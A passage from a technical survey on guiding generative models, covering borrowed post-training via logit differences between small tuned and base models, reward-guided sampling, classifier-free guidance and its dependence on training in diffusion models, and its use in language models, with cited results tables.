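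Da Silva and colleagues linked the extreme confidence of Gemma 2 9B's early layters to distillation, but one unusual model can't confirm that, and its architecture could also explain the confidence. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to look up token vectors and to produce logits, so an early activation that still resembles the current token's vector would give that token a very high score, whatever the training method. Da Silva and colleagues did not test DoLa on Gemma 2, so the model's odd early predictions don't show whether DoLa would help it.

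### Borrowing post-training from a smaller model

Contrasting two models has recently been more successful than contrasting layers. The usual method is the DExperts formula, with a small tuned model as the expert and its base model as the anti-expert. The difference between them estimates how post-training would have changed a larger model.

*RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen2.5 models trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy on one test, MATH500. The last column gives the gain from guidance as a share of the gain from training the large model directly.

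| Large base model | Small pair | Unguided | Guided | Large model after its own training | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 1.5B | 63.8% | 70.3% | 78.2% | 45% |
| 14B | 7B | 63.8% | 77.4% | 78.2% | 94% |
| 32B | 1.5B | 68.6% | 73.7% | 81.3% | 40% |
| 32B | 7B | 68.6% | 79.0% | 81.3% | 82% |
| 32B | 14B | 68.6% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 95% |

It may work so well partly because this training changes few of the model's choices. Ouyang and colleagues gave base models text written by the tuned 32B model, one token at a time. More than 95% of the time, the base model's first choice was the token the tuned model had written. The exceptions were often points where the tuned model checked its work or tried another approach. Earlier evidence from steering vectors also suggested that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the base model already has.

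The 1.5B pair may have produced weak results because it is the smallest pair or because its developers trained it with a different prompt from the one used for guidance. Ouyang and colleagues blame the prompt mismatch. They also suggest that too large a gap between the pair and the large model hinders guidance. The 7B pair recovered more of the gain in the 14B model than in the 32B model on five of six tests.

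These models all belong to one family, which is the easiest case. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) also used a 1.5B Qwen pair to guide three assistants from other families. They matched each assistant's vocabulary to Qwen's by pairing the most similarly spelled tokens. Accuracy on MATH500 rose for all three, by as much as 26 percentage points for EXAONE 3.5 32B. The steered model therefore doesn't have to be a base model or share the pair's pretraining.

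The gains were smaller for a 32B model that had already learned long reasoning from another model's examples. Zhang and colleagues guided it using the effect of reinforcement learning on a similar 1.5B model. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 47.5% on one mathematics competition and from 35.0% to 37.9% on another. Each competition had 30 problems, with eight attempts at each, so the model gave only 11 more correct answers out of 480.

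A small expert also has to give useful scores for text unlike its own. To reduce this mismatch, Zhang and colleagues trained theirs with DPO on answers from both models, preferring the correct one whenever the two disagreed. This extra training, which used only mathematics, raised the guided 32B base model's accuracy on hard mathematics problems from 55.3% to 58.5% but lowered its coding score from 54.1% to 52.4%.

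Guided decoding no longer strictly requires models to share a vocabulary. Developers fix a model's vocabulary before pretraining, and the same position in two models' score lists can stand for different tokens. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) converts each model's token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte, the unit in which computers store text, so that every model chooses from the same small set.

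Guiding the Llama 3.1 8B base model with OLMo 2 1B and its assistant version raised Llama's accuracy on school mathematics from 55% to 77%, although the small assistant scored only 52% by itself. On a broad knowledge test that asked for step-by-step answers, Llama's accuracy rose from 28% to 60%. Part of this gain probably comes from following the answer format, since 28% is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

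None of these studies varied the pretraining of the model being steered. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) came closest, but it copied weight changes, rather than score differences, between five pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. Adding the last checkpoint's fine-tuning changes to the fourth raised its accuracy on MATH500 from 11.6% to 30.6%, close to the 31.4% reached by fine-tuning the fourth directly. Adding them to any of the first three checkpoints brought no improvement. Copied fine-tuning therefore worked only when the receiving checkpoint was capable enough, and it worked best between neighbouring checkpoints. Score differences may be less sensitive to the distance between checkpoints, because they don't require the two models to have similarly arranged weights. Guiding all five checkpoints with the same pair of small models would test this.

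### Guidance from a reward

The second signal can also be a reward, such as a score from a program that checks answers. In *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) write the target as

π(x) ∝ p(x)·e^{r(x)}

where p(x) is the model's probability of writing the whole text x and r(x) is its reward. A model can't usually sample from π directly, because the best next token depends on the reward of text it hasn't written yet. Combining two models has the same problem. Adjusting the scores one token at a time, as the methods above do, only approximates the combined distribution over whole texts.

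One way to sample from a target distribution π is to generate many texts from another distribution q and weight each text x by π(x)/q(x). This fails when q rarely produces texts that are likely under π. If a base model writes a correct solution once in 10,000 attempts, 100 samples have only about a 1% chance of containing one, however accurate the reward is. He et al. reduce the problem by reweighting partial texts as they are generated, but the model still has to generate the right continuations.

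Post-training could therefore help reward guidance by making good answers more common, or hurt it by making the model's answers too uniform. The experiments in He et al. don't settle this, because they improved mathematical reasoning without a reward and did not compare base models with their tuned versions.

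## Why does classifier-free guidance depend on how a diffusion model was trained?

Unlike most guided decoding, classifier-free guidance (CFG) takes both its conditional and unconditional predictions from one network. This works only if the network has learned to make sensible predictions when the condition is missing. Researchers developed CFG for diffusion models, where they can replace only one term of the guidance formula and see how the images change.

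### Learning to remove noise

To train a diffusion model, developers take an image and mix it with random noise ε:

x = α·image + σ·ε

As the noise level rises, α shrinks towards 0 and σ grows, until almost nothing of the image remains. The network receives x and the noise level, and learns to predict ε. Generation starts from pure noise and removes part of the predicted noise at each of tens or hundreds of steps. A conditional model also receives a condition c, such as a class label or a text prompt. Its prediction is ε(c) with the condition and ε(∅) without it.

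If p(x) is the density of noisy images at noise level σ, a perfect network would predict the noise as −σ∇log p(x). The gradient ∇log p(x) points in the direction where the log-density rises fastest, so removing the predicted noise moves x towards more probable images.

### From Bayes' rule to the guidance formula

Classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol introduced in 2021, uses a second network that estimates p(c|x), the probability that a noisy image x belongs to class c. It aims to sample from

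p_γ(x|c) ∝ p(x)·p(c|x)^γ

Values of γ above 1 favour images that the classifier classifies with more confidence. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) lists two drawbacks of classifier guidance: training a classifier for every noise level is expensive, and a separately trained classifier may not match what the diffusion model has learned.

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the classifier. By Bayes' rule,

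p(c|x) = p(x|c)·p(c) / p(x)

Since p(c) doesn't depend on the image, the ratio p(x|c)/p(x) can do the classifier's job. If a noisy image is three times as probable among pictures of malamutes as among pictures in general, that is evidence that it shows a malamute. Putting the ratio into the target gives

p_γ(x|c) ∝ p(x)·[p(x|c)/p(x)]^γ

so the malamute image's overall density is multiplied by 3 at γ = 1 and by 9 at γ = 2. Taking logarithms and then gradients turns the ratio into a difference:

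∇log p_γ(x|c) = ∇log p(x) + γ(∇log p(x|c) − ∇log p(x))

Multiplying everything by −σ turns each gradient into a noise prediction:

ε_γ = ε(∅) + γ(ε(c) − ε(∅))

The derivation assumes perfect predictions. Ho and Salimans point out that the difference between two learned predictions is not, in general, the gradient of any classifier, and that classifiers built from imperfect generative models come with no guarantees. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (Tang, Bao and colleagues, 2025) adds that following the guided prediction step by step does not exactly produce the intended distribution, even in theory. The case for CFG is therefore mostly empirical, but strong. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that guidance at γ = 1.5 lowered the Fréchet inception distance (FID) of DiT-XL/2, a transformer that generates images, from 9.62 to 2.27. FID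 measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better.

### Teaching one network both predictions

A model that always receives a condition during training isn't trained to predict ε(∅). Ho and Salimans solved this with condition dropout. They trained as usual, except that they replaced each example's class label with an empty token ∅ at a fixed probability. The empty token contains no information about the image, so the prediction with the smallest average error is the one that suits images in general. The same weights produce both the conditional and unconditional predictions, and the change takes one line of code. Developers still use condition dropout, and *Simplex Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the same procedure for a model that generates tokens.

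CFG therefore inherently depends on how the model was trained. Without condition dropout, the network has never received ∅ as an input, and nothing in training determines what the network predicts for it. If there are only a few classes, the unconditional prediction can instead be computed from the conditional ones, because p(x) is the sum of p(x|c)p(c) over all classes. But this requires running the network once per class at every step, which is infeasible for text prompts.

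Ho and Salimans also varied the dropout rate, training three models for 400,000 steps each on small images from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They scored the models' images with FID and with the Inception Score, which is high when a standard classifier classifies each image confidently and the images cover many classes. The last two columns compare the models at the same Inception Score of about 131.

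| Examples without a label | FID at γ = 1 | Inception Score at γ = 2 | γ needed for a score of 131 | FID at that γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.80 | 170 | 1.6 | 7.19 |
| 20% | 1.80 | 158 | 1.7 | 7.73 |
| 50% | 2.21 | 131 | 2.0 | 9.13 |

The dropout rate used in training changed the effect of a given γ. The model with 50% dropout needed stronger guidance to reach the same Inception Score, and had a worse FID at that score. Some of that loss is unrelated to guidance, because this model had far fewer labelled examples to learn from and was already worse without guidance (γ = 1). Ho and Salimans conclude that the unconditional task needs only a small part of a network's capacity. They didn't test dropout below 10%, so the experiment doesn't show how little is enough.

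Any comparison also has to account for γ, because strong guidance makes images easier to recognise but less varied. With 10% dropout, the table shows FID improving from 1.80 to 1.55 at γ = 1.1 and then worsening to 26 at γ = 5, while the Inception Score rises from 54 to 260.

### How fine-tuning can spoil the unconditional prediction

Many specialised image generators are fine-tuned versions of a general one such as Stable Diffusion. Their developers usually drop the condition in only 5% to 20% of the fine-tuning examples, so the unconditional prediction gets little practice on the new data while the weights it depends on keep changing. Rearranging the guidance formula shows why this matters:

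ε_γ = γ·ε(c) − (γ − 1)·ε(∅)

If ε(∅) is wrong by e, the guided prediction is wrong by −(γ − 1)e, which is zero at γ = 1 and −4e at γ = 5.

In *Unconditional Priors Matter! Improving Conditional Generation of Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models*, Phunyaphibarn, Lee and colleagues (2025) first checked whether fine-tuning had damaged models' ability to generate images without a condition. They generated 5,000 such images from each of several models. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had an Inception Score of 14.1. Three models descended from the Stable Diffusion 1 series scored lower, at 9.1 (Zero-1-to-3), 5.9 (InstructPix2Pix) and 2.7 (Versatile Diffusion, which had gone through three rounds of fine-tuning).

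They then took the unconditional prediction from a different model and kept everything else:

ε_γ = ε_base(∅) + γ(ε_tuned(c) − ε_base(∅))

This needs no training, only a second model in memory. They tried it on five types of model, with these results:

| Model and task | Measure | Own unconditional prediction | Base model's | Best substitute tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-1-to-3: new views of an object | LPIPS error (lower is better) | 0.182 | 0.163 | 0.158 (Stable Diffusion 2.1) |
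| Versatile Diffusion: variations on an image | FID (lower is better) | 8.38 | 6.68 | 6.29 (PixArt-α) |
| DiT-XL/2 tuned on SUN397: scenes by category | FID (lower is better) | 17.12 | 14.51 | – |
| DynamiCrafter: video from an image and text | Subject consistency (higher is better) | 90.8 | 91.5 | – |
| InstructPix2Pix: image editing | Predicted human preference (higher is better) | −0.51 | −0.46 | −0.36 (PixArt-α) |

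LPIPS measures how different two images look, here the generated view and the true one. The base model for Zero-1-to-3 and Versatile Diffusion is Stable Diffusion 1.4.

The gains for DynamiCrafter and InstructPix2Pix are small, and not every measure improved. DynamiCrafter's videos, for example, contained slightly less movement. Both models take two conditions, so their guidance formula has a second term, which is trained by dropping one condition and keeping the other. The base model can't supply that term because it never learned the condition that is kept, so the researchers left the term unchanged.

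### Is the spoiled prediction the cause?

The swap is much better evidence of cause than a comparison between released models. It changes only the unconditional prediction and keeps γ, the sampling procedure and the fine-tuned weights that produce ε(c) the same, so any change in the images must come from that prediction. The fine-tuned model also started as a copy of its base or of a close descendant, so further training made the two unconditional predictions differ.

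Two other results fit this explanation. The swap helped less with adapter methods such as ControlNet, which degrade the unconditional prediction less. It also brought no benefit to a DiT model fine-tuned on Caltech101, which has 9,145 images (FID was 24.05 before and 24.15 after). That fine-tuning used 20,000 steps of 64 images. If it drew on the whole collection, the model trained on each image about 140 times, including about 14 times without its label. With SUN397, which has 108,754 images, the same number of steps trains the model on each image without its label only about once. Food101 is close to SUN397 in this respect, but the swap improved its FID much less, from 18.31 to 17.67, so the amount of training without labels doesn't fully explain the differences.

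If the damage comes from (γ − 1)e, replacing the unconditional prediction should help more as the guidance scale γ rises. It did in Versatile Diffusion. On a test with 5,000 images, the model's own FID rose from 38.0 at γ = 2.5 to 44.8 at γ = 7.5, while FID with the unconditional prediction from Stable Diffusion 1.4 stayed between 35.2 and 36.1. Zero-1-to-3 showed no such trend. With its own unconditional prediction, its error was also lower at γ = 4 (0.170) than at the γ = 5 used for the main result (0.182). Comparing each version at its best setting roughly halves the improvement gained by using Stable Diffusion 2.1's prediction, from 0.024 to 0.012.

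It is less certain that the swap works because the new prediction is better. A fine-tuned model's ε(∅) describes the kind of images it was tuned on, while the base model's describes images in general. Subtracting the base model's prediction therefore amplifies everything learned in fine-tuning as well as the condition, much as guided decoding does when it subtracts a base language model from its tuned version. The results with PixArt-α hint that this effect matters. Its unconditional images had an Inception Score of only 9.2, barely above Zero-1-to-3's own, yet it was the best substitute for two of the three models on which the team compared several. One way to separate the two explanations would be to train a fine-tuned model's unconditional prediction further while leaving its conditional prediction unchanged.

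### Folding guidance into a single pass

Training can also remove the unconditional prediction altogether. Developers have good reason to do this, because CFG runs the network twice at every step, which doubles the computation for each image.

Meng, Rombach and colleagues (2022), in *On Distillation of Guided Diffusion Models*, trained a student network to produce the guided prediction directly:

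student(x, c, γ) ≈ ε(∅) + γ(ε(c) − ε(∅))

The student started from the original model's weights and received γ as an extra input. For each training example, the researchers drew γ at random between 1 and 5, so one student learned the whole range. In a second stage, they repeatedly halved the number of steps by training each new student to do in one step what its predecessor did in two.

On small ImageNet images at γ = 1.3, the original model reached an FID of 2.36 with 1,024 steps and two passes per step. The student reached 2.05 with eight steps and one pass per step. At γ = 5, the student was slightly worse than the original, with an FID of 26.6 against 23.9.

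Such a distilled model still lets users adjust guidance strength, but it has no separate ε(∅) to inspect or replace. In principle, a user could recover ε(∅) as 2·student(x, c, 1) − student(x, c, 2), because the conditional terms cancel. This would require a second pass again, and any mismatch between student and teacher would affect the result. Recovery is impossible if the student learned only one value of γ.

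The loss affects FLUX, a popular family of distilled image generators. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Flow Sampling Enhancement*, note that many methods for improving guidance adjust the balance between the two predictions, so they don't apply to such models. Their method instead alters the numerical representation of the prompt. At each stage of generation, the software takes a small denoising step with an exaggerated version of this representation, then steps back towards noise with a weaker version. The net movement approximates the direction that CFG would amplify.

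The method raised the scores of all three generators tested on ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences. On one set of prompts, the score rose from 86.6 to 99.2 for FLUX-Lite, from 97.5 to 100.9 for FLUX-Dev, and from 85.1 to 101.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, which still has an explicit unconditional prediction. So the prompt still has an effect after distillation, but the simplest way of amplifying that effect is no longer available.

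Tang and colleagues moved guidance into the original training run, which makes a separate student unnecessary. Normally the network learns to predict the noise ε. They changed the target to

ε + (γ − 1)(ε(c) − ε(∅))

where the two predictions come from a slowly updated copy of the network itself. DiT-XL/2 trained this way had an FID of 2.03 with one pass per step, compared with 2.27 for ordinary training and CFG. For a related model, SiT-XL/2, the figures were 1.34 and 2.06. The standard version still uses condition dropout, because the training target requires ε(∅). After training, image generation no longer needs it.

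### When a trained unconditional prediction adds little

Condition dropout doesn't guarantee that guidance will be worth using. In *CoBit*, Batzolis, Girolami and Ambrogioni (2026) built a text diffusion model that represents each token as a string of bits and denoises all the bits at once. They trained a 130-million-parameter version to solve school mathematics problems by writing short Python programs. They left the problem out of 10% of the training examples, so the model learned to make predictions both with and without it.

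Guidance was compared with a simpler adjustment, lowering the temperature τ, which needs no unconditional prediction. The model's push towards likely outputs is divided by τ, so values below 1 strengthen that push. The table gives the share of 1,319 problems solved.

| Guidance scale | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (no amplification) | 25.9% | 30.7% | 31.7% | 31.9% |
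| γ = 2 | 26.9% | 30.6% | 30.1% | 27.2% |
| γ = 3 | 28.0% | 29.3% | 30.1% | 13.3% |
| γ = 5 | 26.6% | 29.2% | 28.7% | 4.6% |
| γ = 12 | 24.6% | 27.5% | 29.0% | 0.0% |

Guidance alone peaked at 28.0%, while lowering the temperature alone reached 31.9%, and combining the two never beat that. The small gain from guidance may be due to chance, since it amounts to about 28 more problems solved in a single run, and 28.0% is within the unguided model's 95% confidence interval (23.6% to 28.3%). Lowering the temperature gained six points, which put the score well above that interval.

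One possible reason is that amplifying the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions does little to fix broken code. Valid Python looks much the same whatever the problem is, so the two predictions should be largely similar in the parts that make code valid. Many of the original failures were broken code, since the share of programs that ran without an error rose from 60.5% to 75.2% at the lowest temperature in the table.

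Training could also be responsible, but the experiment can't show this because every guided result comes from one checkpoint with one dropout rate. Batzolis and colleagues caution that the experiment is not a matched test of larger models trained for guidance.

### Guidance from a worse version of the same model

Some kinds of guidance don't need an unconditional prediction. *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (2024) introduced autoguidance, which contrasts the model with a smaller or less trained version of itself. Both versions receive the same condition:

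ε_γ = ε_weak(c) + γ(ε_strong(c) − ε_weak(c))

This is close to contrastive decoding in language models, where an early checkpoint can serve as the weak model.

Autoguidance is consistent with the swap experiments, even though it benefits from a bad second prediction and the method in those experiments benefits from a good one. To see why, consider an invented example with single numbers, in which the right value is 10 and the strong model predicts 11.

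| Weak model's prediction | Its error | Guided prediction at γ = 1.5 | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Same direction, larger | 13 + 1.5 × (11 − 13) = 10 | 0 |
| 7 | Opposite direction | 7 + 1.5 × (11 − 7) = 13 | 3 |

A weak model helps if it makes the strong model's mistakes more severely, because moving away from its prediction then also moves away from those mistakes. A smaller or less trained copy of the strong model often does this. A damaged unconditional prediction may not, since fine-tuning can introduce errors that the conditional prediction doesn't share. Phunyaphibarn and colleagues note that, in the autoguidance experiments, some ways of degrading the guiding model made images worse.

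Autoguidance removes the need for condition dropout but still depends on training history, because someone must have trained a suitable weak version of the model or saved an early checkpoint. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) needs neither, because it makes the weak prediction by running the finished model with its dropout layers switched on. These layers randomly disable parts of the computation, normally only during training, and are unrelated to condition dropout. The method requires a network with dropout layers, since otherwise the two predictions would be identical and there would be no difference to amplify.

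### Steering a model that never received a condition

A diffusion model can be steered even if it has never received any condition. In *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026) steered such models towards chosen classes using labelled example images and no further training.

Their method has two parts because the information in the model's activations changes with the noise level. While the image is still mostly noise, they use simple statistics to calculate how the output of a basic denoiser fitted to the target class would differ from that of one fitted to all the images. They add this difference, a crude imitation of ε(c) − ε(∅), to the model's estimate of the finished image. Later, they add a steering vector to the activations of one block of the network, scaled to the length of those activations. The vector comes from a classifier that separates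 activations for the target class from the rest. They then amplify its effect with a CFG-like formula, using the steered and unsteered predictions in place of the conditional and unconditional ones.

| Target | Their method | Best earlier method without extra training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 everyday classes (CIFAR-10) | 96.6% | 77.1% |
| 4 ImageNet classes | 75.8% | 59.8% |
| 4 bird species | 14.1% | 2.2% |

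The figures are the share of generated images that a separate classifier assigned to the target. On CIFAR-10, the method also beat classifier guidance, which reached 86.0% with a classifier trained on noisy images. Most of the effect came from the steering vector, which reached 94.8% by itself.

For the first two rows, the models' training data included the relevant images without their labels. The model had learned what hamsters look like without being told which pictures showed them. For the birds, the researchers used a model trained on ImageNet, which lacks three of the four species and includes the fourth only under the general category of hummingbird. The low success rate suggests that steering works poorly for content a model has hardly seen.

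But birds are also hard to tell apart, which accounts for some of the drop. The hardest of the four ImageNet classes was the kuvasz, a large white dog, with a success rate of only 30.5% even though the model had trained on pictures of it. Most of the failures looked like similar breeds. The scarlet macaw, one of the three missing species, reached 28.1%, while the fairy tern and the brown-headed cowbird stayed below 4%.

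Results on face images also suggest that the training data matters. In the dataset Wang and colleagues used, only 1% of the pictures show blond men, and 97% of the blond people are women, so a vector for blond hair can also push the image towards a female face. Steering succeeded in 68% of attempts to produce a blond man and 98% of attempts to produce a man with another hair colour. The imbalance could have affected these results through the diffusion model's training or through the example images used to build the vectors, which came from the same kind of data.

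## Does classifier-free guidance work in language models that were not trained for it?

Image generators need condition dropout to learn to predict without a condition, but ordinary language models learn this in normal training. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, attribute this to the limited length of training passages. Many passages start partway through a document, after the title, question or instruction, while others include it, so the model learns to continue text both with and without that context.

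To apply CFG, the software runs the model twice for every new token. One pass receives the prompt c and the answer so far. The other receives only the last token of the prompt and the answer so far. The guidance formula is the same as for images, with log-probabilities in place of noise predictions.

Users can also give the second pass a different prompt, called a negative prompt. If c is an instruction to write a sad response and the negative prompt is the assistant's usual instruction, guidance mostly amplifies the sadness.

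### What guidance multiplies

Guidance requires a model that can predict without the condition and whose predictions change in a useful way when the condition is added. Suppose a model receives the label "health" and has three possible next tokens: "medication", "furniture" and "something". Without the label, all three have the same logit. The table shows three invented models that respond to the label differently. Each cell lists the values for the three tokens in that order.

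| Invented model | Change in logits from the label | Probabilities at γ = 1 | Probabilities at γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the label | +1 / +0.1 / 0 | 56% / 23% / 21% | 90% / 6% / 4% |
| Barely uses the label | +0.1 / +0.1 / 0 | 34% / 34% / 31% | 36% / 36% / 27% |
| Has learned a wrong association | +0.1 / +0.2 / 0 | 33% / 37% / 30% | 32% / 44% / 24% |

Guidance multiplies whatever the model has learned about the condition, including noise, so at γ = 3 every change triples. In the first model, 1 and 0.1 become 3 and 0.3, and "medication" becomes much more likely than "furniture". In the second, both changes become 0.3, so the two words stay tied however high γ goes. In the third, stronger guidance makes the right word less likely.

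A weak effect can still be useful if it favours the right token, because a large γ amplifies it. At γ = 10, changes of 0.2 and 0.1 become 2 and 1. But a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and the same γ would also magnify every small error among them.

### The first large test

Sanchez and colleagues applied CFG to 15 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 1 families without further training. The table shows accuracy on nine standard tests for one model from each family, without guidance and at γ = 1.5.

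| Test | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | Pythia 6.9B | Llama 1 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA: last word of a passage | 51.2 → 62.5 | 67.1 → 78.8 | 73.6 → 81.3 |
| SciQ: science questions | 76.1 → 82.4 | 84.3 → 89.7 | 66.3 → 75.4 |
| ARC-easy: school science | 51.1 → 56.5 | 61.3 → 67.4 | 52.5 → 58.9 |
| ARC-challenge: harder school science | 28.5 → 30.0 | 35.2 → 36.1 | 41.5 → 43.9 |
| HellaSwag: choosing an ending | 50.9 → 52.4 | 64.0 → 66.5 | 73.0 → 76.9 |
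| PIQA: everyday physics | 70.5 → 71.3 | 76.3 → 77.4 | 77.4 → 79.8 |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions | 61.8 → 62.6 | 63.7 → 64.6 | 73.1 → 71.8 |
| TriviaQA: trivia | 14.7 → 15.2 | 28.2 → 27.2 | 56.0 → 52.7 |
| Winogrande: resolving an ambiguous reference | 58.3 → 55.6 | 61.1 → 60.3 | 67.1 → 65.5 |

Guidance raised LAMBADA scores for all 15 models, by 5 to 15 points. With it, Llama 1 7B beat the previous best score achieved without examples in the prompt, which was 77.9% by the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. Guidance lowered Winogrande scores for all 15 models, and the researchers don't know why.

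BoolQ is the most interesting test for the role of training because the results differ by model family. Guidance lowered accuracy in all four Llama models but in none of the GPT-2 or Pythia models, including Pythia 12B, which is larger than the smallest Llama. The Llama models were trained on different data and far more of it, but they also scored higher without guidance, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

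Gains on these tests don't necessarily mean that the models followed their prompts more closely. With ∅ again standing for the missing condition, an answer's score at γ = 1.5 is

1.5·log p(answer | question) − 0.5·log p(answer | ∅)

The second term penalises answers to which the model assigns high probability whatever the question. Part of the improvement may therefore come from correcting a bias towards common phrases.

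Strong guidance can make longer outputs worse. On 164 Python problems, a 350-million-parameter code model solved 11.0% on the first attempt without guidance, 11.8% at γ = 1.1 and 8.6% at γ = 2. Even at γ = 1.1, the share solved at least once in 100 attempts fell from 22.0% to 20.1%, because guidance makes the attempts more alike. The published figures for the two larger code models are identical to each other, presumably by mistake, so they add little evidence.

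The test closest to ordinary steering used GPT4All, an early open assistant. Sanchez and colleagues changed its system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer gives an assistant, and used the default one as the negative prompt. They asked people whether the guided or unguided response followed the new instruction better. At a guidance scale of γ = 3, people chose the guided response 75% of the time. They also judged it about as relevant to the user's question as the unguided one. The 611 votes covered six guidance scales, so the 75% figure probably comes from about 100 votes.

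Instead of running a second pass for guidance, a user could put that computation toward a larger model. Sanchez and colleagues compared guided models with unguided ones of twice the size on nine tests. They found no significant difference on five, while the guided models did better on two and the larger models on two. The two options are therefore roughly competitive, although the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that they are equal.

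Classifier-free guidance doesn't replace post-training. In Falcon 7B, it made the base model's predictions about as concentrated as those of the instruction-tuned version, but the two models mostly favoured different tokens.

### When post-training has already done the work

Guidance also had uneven effects on assistants in later work. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) contrasted predictions with and without the system prompt and added the plausibility threshold from contrastive decoding. Guidance improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on most of their tests but did little or nothing for a Llama model they had tuned with DPO to obey system prompts.

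They suggest that CFG amplifies a model's existing mechanisms for following system prompts. That explains why CFG works in Llama 3.1 but not why it adds so little after DPO, which should have strengthened those mechanisms. In about a third of the DPO preference pairs, the rejected response answered the same question but followed a different system prompt. DPO therefore trained the model directly on the contrast that CFG exaggerates, which may have left CFG little to add. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because the tuned model also began with better scores and had less room to improve.

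*Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* reported in May 2026 that developers had not widely adopted classifier-free guidance for running large language models.

### Guidance in masked diffusion language models

Masked diffusion language models are closer to image generators. They start with an answer made entirely of masks (blanks) and fill it in over many steps. Developers still need a stand-in for the missing condition. *Adaptive Classifier-Free Guidance via Dynamic Low-Confidence Masking* (2025) says the common choice is a fully masked input, but that this fixed baseline can become a poor match as the text fills in. *Simple Denoising Diffusion Language Models* (2025) instead replaces the prompt with random tokens, because general pretraining text rarely comes as matched prompts and responses. Guidance improved its results on several datasets.

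Average results hide large differences between prompts. *Commitment Before Realization* (Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys, 2026) tested LLaDA-Instruct at γ = 3 on 13 tasks, such as including given keywords or writing to a set length, with 200 prompts each. Every task had some prompts that succeeded without guidance, some that needed it, some that it harmed and some that failed either way.

They also looked for the earliest point at which they could switch guidance off without a meaningful loss. The median on each task was between 16% and 42% of the way through generation, except on one task where the model nearly always failed. On three tasks they examined closely, more than half the tokens were still masked at the median point. Compared with full guidance, switching off at each prompt's own point lowered success by at most 2.4 percentage points on any of the 13 tasks. For sentiment, success rose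 from 66.6% to 70.8%, so late guidance had been lowering it. The best time to switch off depended much more on the prompt than on the task, and on most tasks, no early switch was safe for up to half the prompts.

Zhou and colleagues derive a condition for when a small amount of guidance helps. Let δ be the difference between the conditional and unconditional logits for each possible next step, and q the probability that the finished text will succeed after that step. Then

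change in success ≈ (γ − 1)·Cov(δ, q)

The covariance is positive if the condition favours steps that lead to success, zero if it raises every option equally, and negative if it favours the wrong ones. If only "medication" leads to success in the three-token example, the covariance is about 0.23 for the model that uses the label, 0.01 for the one that barely uses it, and −0.002 for the one with the wrong association.

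Diffusion language models also give some evidence that training history matters for the second signal. *How to Guide Your Language Flow* (2026) trained two such models from scratch and guided them with their own early checkpoints, as in autoguidance for images. The checkpoint had to come from an early period when the model's output had little variety. Later checkpoints behaved too much like the finished model and led to excessive guidance. This may explain why autoguidance had been hard to transfer from images to text.

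### Training a model to use labels

If guidance multiplies what a model has learned about a condition, training the model on labelled text should strengthen its effect. Training with labels is older than CFG. In 2019, Keskar and colleagues pretrained a model called CTRL on text that began with control codes, which could indicate the kind of source the text came from. Users could then choose a code to set the style or subject.

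Later work mainly aimed to make models learn faster. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, a method they call MeCo. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average test score of a standard model trained on 240 billion.

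They also tested how labels affected the two kinds of model after training on 160 billion tokens. For each test, they invented a suitable web address, such as one for a quiz site, and put it before the questions. With the address, the standard model's average score rose from 55.7 to 55.8 and the MeCo model's from 56.7 to 57.2. The choice of address mattered more when the prompt had no worked examples. On commonsense questions, the MeCo model scored 54.7 with no address, 60.9 with a trivia site's address and 53.6 with 4chan's.

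A standard model can also make some use of labels that it was never trained to interpret. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made the output of both models less toxic, though the effect was stronger in the MeCo model. Ordinary web text contains many addresses, so even the standard model had probably learned some of what they imply. These experiments used the labels at γ = 1, without amplifying them.

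A language model trained with a label on every document can perform poorly when the label is missing, a problem that ordinary language models avoid. Gao and colleagues put a web address before every document throughout training. Without an address, the resulting model answered 28.8% of harder school science questions correctly, compared with 42.7% for the standard model. Leaving the label out for part of training prevents this, and is similar to the condition dropout that Ho and Salimans introduced for images.

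### The same guidance with and without label training

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, tested directly whether label training makes guidance work better. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. One model was trained with web addresses as labels, another with quality scores, and a third with topic and format. In each case, 90% of documents had a label and 10% had an empty one. The models did not have to predict the labels. A standard model with the same architecture was trained on text from the same source without labels.

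The researchers then gave the models 50 sentence openings about health and 50 about history, and had them write 64 more tokens for each. They compared three conditions: no label, a suitable label at γ = 1, and the same label at γ = 1.5. GPT-4o scored the continuations from 1 to 10 for coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance. Each cell gives the average scores for the three conditions, in the order listed above.

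| Subject and label | Model trained with that kind of label | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Health, address of a medical news site | 8.19 → 8.14 → 8.70 | 7.98 → 7.79 → 8.12 |
| Health, topic and format | 8.01 → 8.26 → 9.07 | 7.75 → 7.79 → 7.66 |
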